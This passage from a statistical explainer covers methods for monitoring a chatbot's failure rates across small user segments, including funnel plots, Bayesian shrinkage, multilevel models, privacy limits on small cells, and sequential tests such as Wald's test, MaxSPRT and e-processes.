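Suppose all 40 segments have a true failure rate of 0.5%, but 20 of them have 60 conversations a week and 20 have 2,000. In an average week, about 15 of the small segments have no failures. The other five have at least one, which gives them an observed failure rate of 1.7% or more. A large segment would need 34 failures to reach that rate, and it almost never has zero. If the team sorts the segments from highest to lowest observed rate, small ones will take about the top five places and the bottom 15. The team may then praise the chatbot's performance in a small segment, such as Icelandic, and investigate it a week later, although the true failure rate hasn't changed.

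A funnel plot shows this pattern. *Funnel plots for comparing institutional performance* (2004), by the statistician David Spiegelhalter, recommends it for comparing hospitals and similar institutions. Each institution is a dot, with its result on the vertical axis and a measure of precision, such as the number of cases, on the horizontal axis. Control limits around the target show how far chance alone is likely to move a result. The limits are wider for smaller institutions, which gives the plot its funnel shape.

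For a target of 0.5%, a healthy cell has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of reaching these upper limits:

| Conversations | Expected failures | Failures at the limit | Failure rate at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.3 | 4 | 6.7% |
| 200 | 1 | 6 | 3.0% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 22 | 1.1% |
| 20,000 | 100 | 133 | 0.67% |
| 200,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 0.55% |

Below about 1,400 conversations, the funnel plot has no lower limit, because even zero failures would not be unusual enough to fall outside it.

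In very large segments, as the last row shows, even a trivial difference triggers an alert unless the limits include a margin. Hospital comparisons have the same problem, because some harmless variation always remains after adjusting for how sick the patients are. REF's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, a case study from Britain's national assessment of university research, describes Spiegelhalter's solution for the National Health Service. He allowed for this extra variation, so the limits almost stop narrowing at high volumes. If healthy segments vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, the upper limit never falls below about 0.8%.

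### Pulling noisy estimates toward the average

A funnel plot shows which results chance could explain, but the team still needs an estimate for each cell. A cell with two failures in 60 conversations has an observed rate of 3.3%, but its true rate is probably lower, because nearly all the larger cells in the grid are below 1%.

Shrinkage combines the cell's own data with what the other cells suggest. Suppose that the true rates for one behavior vary among segments according to a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities. This is the prior, the range of rates the team expects before looking at the cell. It has two parameters, a and b, and its density at rate λ is proportional to

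λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ)

The Poisson probability of x failures in n conversations is proportional to λˣ × e^(−nλ). Multiplying the two gives

λ^(a+x−1) × e^(−(b+n)λ)

which is another gamma distribution, with a + x in place of a and b + n in place of b. The average of a gamma distribution is its first parameter divided by its second, so the new estimate is

estimated rate = (a + x) / (b + n)

The prior therefore works like a failures in b earlier conversations. If a is 2 and b is 400, its average is 0.5%, and the cell with two failures in 60 conversations gets an estimate of (2 + 2) / (400 + 60), or 0.87%. Larger cells move much less:

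| Failures | Observed rate | Estimate after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in 60 | 0% | 0.43% |
| 2 in 60 | 3.3% | 0.87% |
| 0 in 2,000 | 0% | 0.08% |
| 67 in 2,000 | 3.35% | 2.9% |

The calculation also gives the probability that the cell's failure rate exceeds any chosen threshold. Before seeing the cell's data, the team would estimate a 9% chance that the rate is above 1%. After two failures in 60 conversations, that chance rises to 33%, which may justify reading the two failed conversations but not rolling back an update.

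The team can estimate the prior from the grid using empirical Bayes. The team measures the variance of the observed rates, subtracts the variance expected from chance, and treats the remainder as real. The value of b is the average rate divided by this real variance. In the example, the true rates have a standard deviation of 0.35 percentage points, so b is 0.005 / 0.0035², or about 400. If the standard deviation were half as large, the prior would carry as much weight as about 1,600 conversations, and the estimate for two failures in 60 would fall to 0.6%.

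*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the binomial version of this model, which replaces the gamma distribution with a beta distribution. With a prior equivalent to two failures in 400 conversations, this version also gives 0.87%.

Drug regulators have long used shrinkage to search reports of side effects. Without shrinkage, the simplest method is to divide the share of a drug's reports that mention a side effect by the share for all other drugs. The FDA notes that this ratio doesn't adjust for small counts or the number of comparisons, and it also uses a shrinkage method, the Multi-Item Gamma Poisson Shrinker. *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (DuMouchel, 1999) introduced the approach and applied it to tables with millions of cells, most of them containing zero reports or one. If 0.01 reports of a side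 effect are expected by chance and one arrives, the ratio of actual to expected reports is 100. A prior worth one expected report shrinks it to about 2. If one report is expected and 100 arrive, the ratio is also 100, but the same prior shrinks it only to about 50.

### Borrowing from related segments

Older Portuguese speakers have something in common with other Portuguese speakers and with other older users, but shrinking every cell toward the same average ignores this. A multilevel model estimates the effects of language and age from all the data, predicts a rate for each combination, and shrinks each cell's observed rate toward that prediction. If Portuguese speakers have 1.4 times the average failure rate of 0.5% and older users have 1.5 times the average, the predicted rate for older Portuguese speakers is 0.5% × 1.4 × 1.5 = 1.05%. Two failures in 60 conversations then give an estimate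 of 1.35%, compared with 0.87% when shrinking toward the overall average.

Such models can work with very sparse data. *DEPART* (2026) uses one to separate the effect of a language on accuracy from the effects of particular AI models and benchmarks, even though many combinations of language and benchmark have only one trial.

In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) tested a related method on hospital records. Their simulated AI system chose diabetes patients for extra care after discharge. Dividing a sample of 5,000 patients by race, age and sex gives 32 groups, nearly half of them with fewer than 25 patients. The sample included 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, and only six of those 620 were Hispanic.

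Their regression includes a term for each race, age band and sex, plus one for each of the 32 combinations. A penalty on the size of the terms limits how much the groups' estimates can differ. With no penalty, each group keeps its own observed rate, and with a very large one, every group gets the overall average. The software picks a penalty between these extremes by testing how well each option predicts held-out data. This made the estimates considerably more accurate, especially for small groups, and narrowed the confidence intervals by up to 20% without making them miss the true rate too often. Two older shrinkage methods, James–Stein and empirical Bayes, were about as accurate, but Herlihy and colleagues knew of no standard way to calculate confidence intervals for them in this setting.

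The regression can also test whether a combined group has a problem beyond those of the groups it combines. In 4,282 recordings of 105 Black and white men and women, speech-recognition errors seemed to depend on particular combinations of race and sex. But when Herlihy and colleagues averaged each speaker's results first, separate effects of race and sex were enough to explain the differences.

Later studies of language models found similar gains. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) used empirical Bayes to estimate accuracy by topic on a range of question sets. The average squared error was 30% lower than with separate estimates for each topic, and the confidence intervals were 20% narrower. However, separate estimates were slightly better on one collection of text-generation tasks with large groups.

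In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) estimated one model's accuracy on 34 types of task from about 27 graded answers each. The typical error fell from 8.2 percentage points to 5.9. Most of the improvement came from knowing how often earlier models had answered the same questions correctly, and little came from shrinking the estimates toward a common average. In a second test, on users' ratings of chatbot replies from 1 to 100, the best method cut the average width of the intervals in the smallest groups from 15 points to 7.

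All three studies measured fairly common outcomes, such as right answers or referrals for care. None tested a behavior that occurs in one conversation in 200, a rate at which most small cells contain no failures. Kawano and colleagues suggest that smoothing may help even more with rare outcomes, but their model assumes that each group's own estimate follows a bell curve, which is a poor assumption for a count of zero or one. The gamma-Poisson model avoids this problem by modeling the counts directly.

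### Can shrinkage replace corrections for many tests?

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that a good multilevel model makes most corrections for multiple comparisons unnecessary. Methods like Bonferroni's leave the estimates unchanged and require stronger evidence, whereas a multilevel model moves the estimates closer together, so fewer differences look large.

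Let s be the standard error of each group's own estimate, and τ the standard deviation of the true rates. Shrinkage multiplies the difference between two groups by τ²/(s² + τ²), but it multiplies the uncertainty only by the square root of that. The z value for the difference therefore falls:

z after shrinkage = z before / √(1 + s²/τ²)

With the prior used above, the z value for the difference between two cells keeps 91% of its size if each cell has 2,000 conversations. If each has 60, it keeps only 36%, so a z of 3 becomes 1.1.

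Gelman and colleagues tested the idea in simulations based on a study of test coaching in eight schools. The true effects differed a little, but the random error was much larger. Comparing every pair of schools separately produced at least one significant difference in 47% of simulated studies, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right sign. With the multilevel model, 5% of studies had at least one significant difference, and 89% of the differences had the right sign. When the true effects varied twice as much, the model still flagged only 3% of pairs, compared with 12% for separate tests, so it is more reliable partly because it flags fewer differences.

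They also object to the null hypothesis itself, because no two schools are exactly equal. They would rather worry about getting the direction or size of a difference wrong.

If the prior is correct, about 80% of the cells that the model gives an 80% chance of exceeding 1% really do exceed it, whether the team checks ten cells or 10,000. But this guarantee depends on the model, unlike Bonferroni's. The simplest multilevel model also treats the groups as interchangeable, meaning that nobody could say beforehand which would have the higher rate. That may be reasonable for one behavior in 40 segments, but not for wrongful refusals and dangerous instructions together. Gelman and colleagues acknowledge that such complicated structures need more work.

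They also accept that corrections make sense in genetics, where researchers test thousands of genes and most may have no effect. Looking for changes on a dashboard after an update can be more like genetics than education, because the update may leave 980 of 1,000 cells unaffected. A team can reasonably use a multilevel model to estimate failure rates and still require a formal test before an alert triggers drastic action.

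### When the small group really is harmed

The most serious objection to shrinkage is that it can hide the failures the grid is meant to find. Suppose the chatbot gives Icelandic speakers dangerous medical advice in 5% of conversations, ten times the normal rate. A typical week has three failures in 60 conversations, and shrinkage turns that into an estimate of 1.1%. The estimate is this low because a 5% rate is almost impossible under the model's assumptions, which makes chance the likelier explanation for most of the failures.

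A method can improve the estimates for 39 ordinary segments while worsening the estimate for the harmed segment, so better average accuracy does not answer this objection. Small groups may also differ systematically from large ones. In the chatbot ratings that Kawano and colleagues studied, the groups with the least data were also the least satisfied, so pulling their estimates toward the overall average would have made them look more satisfied than they were.

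Shrinkage can also make intervals too narrow. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) simulated school test results for ethnic groups in each US state, including Pacific Islander groups that averaged about two students. An ordinary multilevel model gave precise but overconfident estimates. A method that adapts how much each group borrows from the others gave wider intervals that contained the true value more often.

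A prior that allows for outliers addresses the objection directly. Suppose the team assumes that 95% of cells follow the original prior, but that 5% come from a much wider distribution with an average failure rate of 5%. The estimates for the Icelandic cell then rise much faster:

| Weeks | Failures | Original prior | Prior allowing outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 in 60 | 1.1% | 2.9% |
| 4 | 12 in 240 | 2.2% | 4.9% |
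| 10 | 30 in 600 | 3.2% | 5.0% |

The drawback is that chance highs and lows affect the estimates more. A healthy cell with two chance failures in 60 conversations gets an estimate of 1.3% instead of 0.9%. DuMouchel's shrinkage method also combines two gamma distributions, because a few drug reactions are likewise far more common than you would expect from the rest of the table.

More data helps under any prior. If the team has graded only 60 of the available conversations, it can grade more. It can also use a classifier to pick out risky conversations, grade those more often, and correct the estimate for the uneven sampling. Suppose a segment has 10,000 conversations and 50 failures, 40 of them among 500 conversations the classifier marks as risky. Grading 1,000 conversations at random would find about five failures, and the estimated total would have a standard error of 21. If the team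 instead grades all 500 risky conversations and 500 of the other 9,500, it finds about 40 failures. Each failure from the second group counts as 19, because the team graded one in 19 of those conversations. The standard error falls to about 13, and most of the remaining uncertainty comes from failures the classifier missed.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system like this that Pinterest uses to measure how often its users see prohibited content. At the same labeling cost, the system raised the share of violations in the graded sample by six to 11 times. In simulations, moderate oversampling made the confidence intervals 46% narrower, but relying too heavily on the risk scores made them nearly three times as wide as they were with moderate oversampling. Estimates must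 be corrected for the oversampling. When Kawano and colleagues sampled disliked chatbot replies at twice the usual rate and did not correct for it, the estimates stayed wrong however many replies they used.

If the segment really has only 60 conversations a week, the team can combine several weeks or write test prompts that imitate the group's requests. Even Pinterest, which grades 10,000 to 100,000 items a day in each policy area, compares seven-day averages, which lets it detect changes of about 5% to 6.5%. But a long average is slow to reflect a recent change. If the failure rate in the Icelandic cell doubled from about 0.5% to 1% five weeks ago, the 30-week average is still only 0.58%.

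The dashboard should also show how uncertain the estimate for a small cell is. For two failures in 60 conversations, it could display the count, the exact interval of 0.4% to 11.5%, the shrunken estimate of 0.9% and the 33% chance that the rate exceeds 1%. The shrunken estimate is useful for ranking cells, but shrinking toward the average can hide a harmed group, so reviewers also need the raw count and exact test.

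### Cells too small to show

Very small cells can expose the people in them. If a dashboard reports that one of three Icelandic teenagers talked to the chatbot about self-harm, a colleague or parent may work out who it was. Health agencies often withhold counts below ten for this reason. The minimum cell size should apply to people as well as conversations, because 60 conversations may come from only three users.

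Hiding one count may not be enough. If the dashboard shows 31 failures for all languages and the visible languages add up to 29, anyone can subtract to find the missing two. Agencies therefore hide a second cell or round the totals. Shrinkage offers little protection because someone who knows the prior and the number of conversations can multiply 0.87% by 460 and subtract the prior's 2 failures to recover the original count.

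Withholding small cells also hides their failures from anyone looking at the dashboard. The usual alternative is to combine them into a category such as "other," but Herlihy and colleagues warn that this can hide harm to the groups inside it. A developer can instead keep small cells out of the general display but let the monitoring software test them. If one triggers an alert, a few reviewers with permission to see the conversations can investigate it.

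## Checking results as the data arrive

A cell with 60 conversations a week needs about 30 weeks of data before a test is likely to detect a doubled failure rate. Safety teams won't and shouldn't wait that long to look at the results, because people may be getting dangerous advice in the meantime. But testing the running total every week raises the false-alarm rate far above the test's stated rate.

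### How false alarms build up

In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how often a researcher who repeatedly tests data as they accumulate, at the 5% level, will find a significant result when there is no real effect. The middle column gives their figures for data that follow a bell curve. The last column gives the corresponding figures if every test used completely new data.

| Number of looks | Chance of a false alarm, accumulating data | Chance of a false alarm, new data each time |
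|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 50 | 32% | 92% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |

Repeatedly testing a dataset as it grows raises the false-alarm rate less than testing new data each time, because successive tests share most of their data and tend to give the same result. Even so, after ten tests the false-alarm rate is nearly four times that of a single test.

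Recent simulations give similar results. Ebrahim (2026), in *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression*, describes a test of whether a medical model's predicted risks are still accurate as new patients arrive. Running the test ten times at the 5% level raised the false-alarm rate to 21%. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated a trial of a reading app that had no effect, checking the results after every ten pupils per group. The chance of a false alarm was 19.5% after ten checks and 37.6% after 100.

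Each time someone checks a dashboard, every cell is another chance for a false alarm. *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction* (2026) simulated 40 profiles whose true risk lay exactly on a decision boundary. With one look at the data, at least one of the 40 ordinary 95% intervals wrongly excluded the boundary in 18.9% of runs. With 20 looks, this happened in 76.2% of runs.

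A team that keeps checking its results forever against a fixed threshold is certain to get a false alarm eventually. Suppose it uses a 5% threshold and checks after 100 conversations, then 10,000, then a million, and so on. At each later check, 99% of the data are new, so the result hardly depends on the earlier ones and has roughly a 5% chance of being a false alarm. A stricter fixed threshold, such as 0.1%, only delays the false alarm.

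The false-alarm rate rises slowly with repeated looks. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated 1,479 looks at a survey experiment that grew to 100 million respondents, and the ordinary test's false-alarm rate had passed 90% only by the end. For a dashboard, the increase that matters happens in the first few dozen looks.

### Planning the looks in advance

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among a fixed number of looks. Ebrahim tested at 0.5% on each of ten looks, and the overall false-alarm rate fell to 3.0%. This is Bonferroni's method, which is stricter than necessary because it ignores the overlap between looks. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis of trial data*, credit McPherson with putting better thresholds in a table that doctors could use. With ten looks, a threshold of 1.07%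 each time keeps the overall rate at 5%.

Such plans are called group-sequential designs. Stuart Pocock's version uses the same threshold at every look, as McPherson's table does. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's starts with an extremely strict threshold and relaxes it. For five equally spaced looks and an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, the p-value must be below:

| Share of the data collected | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
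|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 40% | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 60% | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 80% | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 100% | 0.016 | 0.041 |

Trial statisticians came to favor O'Brien–Fleming and similar designs because the early looks barely reduce the power of the final test. A team watching for dangerous medical advice may prefer Pocock's design, because under O'Brien–Fleming early harm would trigger an alarm only if the evidence were overwhelming.

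Both designs require the team to fix the number and timing of the looks in advance. Gordon Lan and David DeMets relaxed this requirement in 1983 with a spending function, which sets how much of the 5% the team may have used by the time it has collected a given share of the data. A function that imitates O'Brien–Fleming allows about 0.01% by the time a quarter of the data are in, 0.6% at the halfway point and 2.4% at three quarters. The team can look at any time, as long as the results don't influence the timing. At each look, it calculates the threshold from the amount that has become available since the previous one.

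But a share of the data can be calculated only if the total is planned. A spending function therefore suits a two-week check after a model update. A dashboard that runs indefinitely has no planned total, and once the team has used up the 5%, it can't raise another alert without exceeding that limit. *Mitigating the Winner's Curse While Controlling Multiplicity* (2026) describes a five-look test for drug trials that gave false alarms in 4.5% of simulated trials when used as planned. The test's guarantee no longer applies if investigators reuse the same thresholds at extra looks.

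### Wald's test

Abraham Wald had already developed a test for continuous checking in the 1940s. His sequential probability ratio test compares two specific hypotheses. In the running example, they are a normal failure rate of 0.5% and a doubled rate of 1%. After each conversation, the team updates the ratio

probability of the data if the rate is 1% / probability of the data if the rate is 0.5%

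A failure is twice as likely at the higher rate, so it multiplies the ratio by 2. A conversation without a failure multiplies it by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995. The test ends when the ratio crosses either of two limits:

- **Alert:** power / α, which is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16 for 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate
- **Declare the cell healthy:** (1 − power) / (1 − α), which is 0.20 / 0.95 = 0.21

The test needs an average of about 980 conversations if the rate has doubled and 870 if it hasn't. A fixed-sample test with the same error rates needs about 1,800. Most of the reduction comes from cells where the answer becomes obvious early. When one of the two hypotheses is exactly right, no test with the same error rates needs fewer conversations on average.

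Stopping early because a cell looks healthy can't cause a false alarm, as *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) notes about a similar rule, but it can cause a missed failure. The lower limit poses a different problem on a dashboard, because a team that declares a cell healthy still has to watch it the following week.

### Watching new vaccines

Wald's test also requires the team to choose one higher rate in advance. Martin Kulldorff's maximized version, MaxSPRT, uses whichever higher rate fits the data best. If a cell has c failures when μ were expected, and c is greater than μ, the logarithm of the ratio is

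c × ln(c/μ) − (c − μ)

Picking the best-fitting rate after seeing the data exaggerates the evidence, so the alert limit has to be higher. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) reports a simulation with up to 500 tosses of a fair coin per run and an alert when the ratio reached 20. False alarms occurred in 4.2% of runs when the alternative rate was chosen beforehand, and in 22.5% when the best-fitting rate was used.

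MaxSPRT corrects for this by setting the limit according to the planned length of surveillance. If the team plans to stop once the expected number of failures reaches ten, the logarithm must reach about 3.5. An alert then requires five failures by the time one is expected, 12 by the time five are expected, or 20 by the time ten are expected. The ordinary test, run once at the end of the week, requires only 16.

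The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network of US health plans that works with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, monitors new vaccines this way. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* reports that investigators first tried weekly monitoring on old records, using only what they would have known each week, and easily found the link between an early rotavirus vaccine and intussusception, a dangerous bowel blockage. The manufacturer had withdrawn that vaccine in 1999. The network adopted the system for routine use in 2005.

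One of its live signals concerned seizures in one-year-olds who had received a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. In 2008, the federal committee that advises on vaccines dropped its preference for the combined shot. A fuller study later found that the combined shot was followed by about one more fever-related seizure per 2,300 doses than giving the chickenpox vaccine as a separate injection at the same visit.

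MaxSPRT has also performed well on drugs with known risks. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a test on six years of records from about eight million insured people. The method found the known risks of four out of five drugs and gave no signals for two drugs included as harmless controls. A signal still needs confirmation, because a rapid analysis can do little to adjust for differences between people who get a vaccine and those who don't. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* recommends following a rapid analysis with a large, carefully designed study.

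### P-values that remain valid at every look

Technology companies faced the same problem when they began running A/B tests, experiments that show randomly chosen users different versions of a product. Their software displayed p-values that changed daily, and managers stopped the experiment when they liked the result. According to Spotify's *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 1)*, sequential testing became common in this field only after a 2017 paper by Ramesh Johari and colleagues popularized it. Netflix has used such methods, according to freeCodeCamp's *Stop Early Without p-Hacking Using mSPRT and Sequential Testing in Python*.

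Johari's method calculates Wald's ratio for many possible effects and takes a weighted average, with weights fixed in advance. The always-valid p-value is then

1 / (highest average ratio so far)

If the highest ratio so far is 40, the p-value is 0.025. The p-value never rises, even if later data favor the null hypothesis. When there is no real effect, the chance that it ever reaches 0.05 or lower is at most 5%, however often anyone checks and however long the experiment runs. Unlike MaxSPRT, this method doesn't need a planned end.

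### Betting against a healthy cell

The reason is easiest to see by picturing a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that a cell is failing too often. Each failure doubles the gambler's money, and each conversation without one multiplies it by about 0.995. Wald's test uses the same multipliers, so the gambler's money always equals Wald's ratio.

If the cell's true failure rate is 0.5%, the game is fair. The average multiplier is

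0.005 × 2 + 0.995 × (0.99/0.995) = 0.01 + 0.99 = 1

Suppose the gambler quits on reaching $20, or at the end of the year if that never happens. No rule for quitting can make a fair game profitable, so the average amount at the end is still $1. If a share q of gamblers reach $20, they contribute at least $20 × q to that average. The others can't end with less than zero, so q can't be more than 1/20, or 5%.

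The argument works just as well for ten years or a thousand, so the limit applies to the chance of ever reaching $20. If M is the gambler's money and α the allowed false-alarm rate, then in a healthy cell

P(M ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. It also holds if the true rate is below 0.5%, because the gambler then loses money on average. In the running example, the actual chance of a false alarm is about 4%, because the last failure usually takes the gambler somewhat past $20.

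The gambler's running total is an e-process, a series of e-values that remains valid whenever the team chooses to stop. Wald's ratio is one way to produce an e-process, but any betting strategy works if the odds are fair or unfavorable when the cell is healthy and each bet depends only on earlier results.

### How long detection takes

When the cell really is failing, the money grows by multiplication, so its logarithm grows by addition. A failure adds ln 2, or 0.693, and a conversation without one subtracts about 0.00504. If the true failure rate is 1%, the average gain per conversation is

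0.01 × 0.693 − 0.99 × 0.00504 ≈ 0.00194

Reaching $20 requires a total gain of ln 20, or about 3.0. At an average gain of 0.00194 per conversation, that takes roughly 1,500 conversations, which is less than a week of data in a typical cell. The true average is closer to 1,700, again because the last failure usually takes the balance past $20.

In a healthy cell, the logarithm of a gambler's money falls by about 0.00155 per conversation, so a typical gambler has only about five cents left after a week. The average is still $1 because a few lucky gamblers have much more.

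Bonferroni's correction for 1,000 cells raises the target from $20 to $20,000, but the target's logarithm rises only from 3.0 to 9.9. The wait therefore increases from about 1,500 conversations to 5,100, or two and a half weeks. Doubling the number of cells adds only about 360 conversations, because one more failure is enough to double the money. Monitoring a million cells instead of 1,000 would add about 3,600 conversations.

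The same correction seemed to make failures much harder to detect when the team had only one week's count, because it couldn't collect more data to make up for the higher threshold. A test with a fixed sample size can also meet Bonferroni's threshold with a few times as much data, but the team must decide in advance to collect it.

With an e-process, the loss of power delays detection rather than preventing it. With the $20,000 target, it detects about 70% of doubled failure rates within three weeks. Applying Bonferroni's threshold to each week's count separately detects about 41% in the same time. It also allows close to a 5% chance of a false alarm somewhere in the grid every week, while the e-process allows 5% over the whole life of the dashboard. If the cells' data streams meet its conditions, the e-value version of the Benjamini–Hochberg method can use the same running totals and is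 less strict.

### Choosing the bets

The guarantee against false alarms holds even if the guess about the true failure rate is wrong, but a wrong guess can slow detection. A gambler who bets on a 1% rate makes money in the long run only if the true rate is above about 0.72%. If the true rate is 0.7%, which is 40% higher than normal, the gambler gradually loses everything and the dashboard will probably never raise an alert.

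Betting on 1% is also too slow a way to detect severe failures. In the earlier example, Icelandic speakers received dangerous medical advice in 5% of conversations. With the $20,000 target, a gambler betting on 1% would need about 330 conversations to detect this, or more than five weeks of Icelandic traffic, while one betting on 5% would need about 140.

*E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) reports a simulated drug trial in which an e-process with well-chosen bets detected the drug's effect 72% of the time. With bets about a third as large, the e-process grew too slowly and detected the effect only 12% of the time. With bets about 60% larger than the well-chosen ones, it detected the effect 59% of the time. The false-alarm rate stayed below the 2.5% limit in every case.

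A team that doesn't know what failure rate to expect can divide the initial $1 equally among three gamblers who bet on rates of 0.75%, 1% and 5%. Their combined money is still an e-process, because adding fair games gives another fair game. If one gambler has the right rate, the only loss is that this gambler starts with a third of a dollar and so must triple the money one extra time. With the $20,000 target, detection then takes about 155 conversations at a 5% rate, 5,700 at 1% and 20,000 at 0.75%. At 0.75%, that is ten weeks of data for a typical cell, but a gambler betting only on 1% would be close to breaking even and might take many times longer.

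### Intervals that remain valid at every look

A team can run the same kind of test against every possible failure rate, not just 0.5%. The rates not yet rejected form a confidence sequence, an interval that the team can update after every conversation. The chance that the interval ever excludes the true rate is at most 5%. An ordinary 95% interval limits the chance of error to 5% only if the team calculates it once, at a sample size chosen in advance.

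Guaranteeing coverage at every look makes the interval wider. For 20 failures in 2,000 conversations, an ordinary exact interval runs from 0.6% to 1.5%. A confidence sequence that gives equal weight to all rates from 0% to 100% runs from about 0.35% to 2.2%, so it doesn't rule out the normal rate of 0.5%. Putting more weight on plausible rates would narrow it.

A method that ignores how rare failures are can have a much larger margin of error. *Post-Audit Mirage* (2026) describes a monitor that divides the allowed error among all groups and all possible numbers of observations. One version uses Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that works for any yes-or-no outcome. With 1,000 groups and 2,000 conversations in each, its margin of error would be about eight percentage points, 16 times the normal failure rate. The paper also uses a betting-style interval, with bets spread over many possible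 failure rates, which is better suited to rare failures.

Even when an alert is real, peeking exaggerates the failure rate because the test stops when the observed rate is high. In the running example, a cell with a true rate of 1% can trigger an alert after 500 conversations only if it has had at least eight failures, an observed rate of 1.6% or more. The confidence sequence is still valid when the test stops, so the team should report it alongside the observed rate.

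### Monitoring when conditions keep changing

These calculations have assumed a constant failure rate, but users and their questions change. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, developed an e-process that makes almost no assumptions about how they change. Its null hypothesis is that the risk has stayed at or below a limit ε at every moment, given everything that happened before. If zᵢ is the loss on case i, such as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the gambler's money after t cases is

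Mₜ = (1 + λ₁(z₁ − ε)) × (1 + λ₂(z₂ − ε)) × … × (1 + λₜ(zₜ − ε))

Here λ is the size of each bet. With ε at 0.5% and λ fixed at about 1.005, the formula gives the multipliers in the running example, 2 and 0.995. Timans and colleagues instead adjust λ as the data arrive. They bet nothing when the recent average loss is at or below the limit. When it is above the limit, their bet grows with the excess and shrinks as the losses vary more.

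Tests of the method covered three tasks: recognizing images unlike those a classifier was trained on, classifying land use in satellite photographs from later years, and predicting the wear of a ship's gas turbine. Each system's error rate rose over time, and the limit was 10%. Simply watching the average error produced many false alarms in the first task. The e-processes kept false alarms within the allowed 10% but detected problems later than this simple approach. In the image tasks, the version described above detected problems fastest among those with a guarantee.

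Although this method does not test an average over the whole period since monitoring began, as Zhang and colleagues' monitor does, a long record of good results can still delay an alert because the gambler may first have to recover earlier losses. Timans and colleagues reduce the delay by basing decisions on a sliding window of recent data, but this makes misleading evidence and false alarms more likely.

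The guarantee covers each monitored stream separately, so a team monitoring 1,000 cells still needs to correct for multiple testing. The method also requires the outcome of each case, which for a chatbot means a reliable label for every conversation it uses.

Repeat users can also break the guarantee. The null hypothesis requires the risk of failure to stay below the limit given all earlier conversations, but once a gamer's conversation about combat statistics has been counted as a "failure", the same person's next conversation is very likely to be counted as one too. Five in a row multiply the money by 32, enough to take a new gambler past $20. The team can prevent this by betting once per user instead of once per conversation.

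*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) applies sequential testing to audits in which earlier results can guide later questions. An auditor could therefore pursue a suspicious pattern without fixing the number of questions in advance. The paper defines a failure mode as any group that makes up at least a chosen share of the inputs and has an average score below a target.

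### The price of being able to stop at any time

A test that permits unlimited looks reserves some of its allowed error for looks that may never happen, so it detects fewer failures at any given sample size than a test designed for that size. In the running example, the one-cell e-process detects a doubled failure rate within the first 2,000 conversations about 73% of the time, compared with 84% for the ordinary test. But the e-process can continue as more data arrive, and by 4,000 conversations it has detected the doubled rate about 93% of the time.

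The gap between an e-process and an ordinary test can be larger when the bets are less well matched to the true effect. In the simulated reading-app trial from *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, an ordinary test with 200 pupils per group detected a small, real benefit 52% of the time, while the e-process had detected it by then only 21% of the time. With 400 pupils per group, the figures were about 81% and 48%, and by 1,000 the e-process had reached 92%. When the app had no effect, the e-processes gave false alarms about 2% of the time, well below the 5% allowed. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* attributes this low rate partly to the trial's fixed end and partly to bets on effects far from the true one.

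Planned looks fall in between. Sokolova and Sokolov simulated drug trials with 20 looks and a false-alarm limit of 2.5%:

| Method | False alarms | Real effects detected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test repeated at every look | 14.8% | 93.3% |
| Planned looks, O'Brien–Fleming type | 2.5% | 86.1% |
| E-process | 1.2% | 72.3% |

The e-process comes closer to the planned test's detection rate as the effect grows. In Sokolova and Sokolov's most favorable setting, with a large effect and 20 looks, the planned test detected the effect 99.9% of the time and the e-process 98.3%. They recommend planned looks when the schedule is fixed and e-processes when people are likely to look at unplanned times. A safety team following this advice would use planned looks for a two-week test of an update and an e-process for the permanent dashboard.

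### Does it matter why the team stopped?

Many Bayesian statisticians think adjusting for repeated checks is unnecessary. Suppose two teams each observe 20 failures in 2,000 conversations. One planned to stop at 2,000, while the other checked constantly and stopped because the count looked bad. For both teams, the data are about 48 times as likely if the failure rate is 1% as if it is 0.5%, so a Bayesian multiplies the prior odds by 48 in either case. A p-value also depends on what else each team might have done, which seems irrelevant to whether the cell is failing. *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* (2026) cites a 2014 paper by Jeffrey Rouder for this view.

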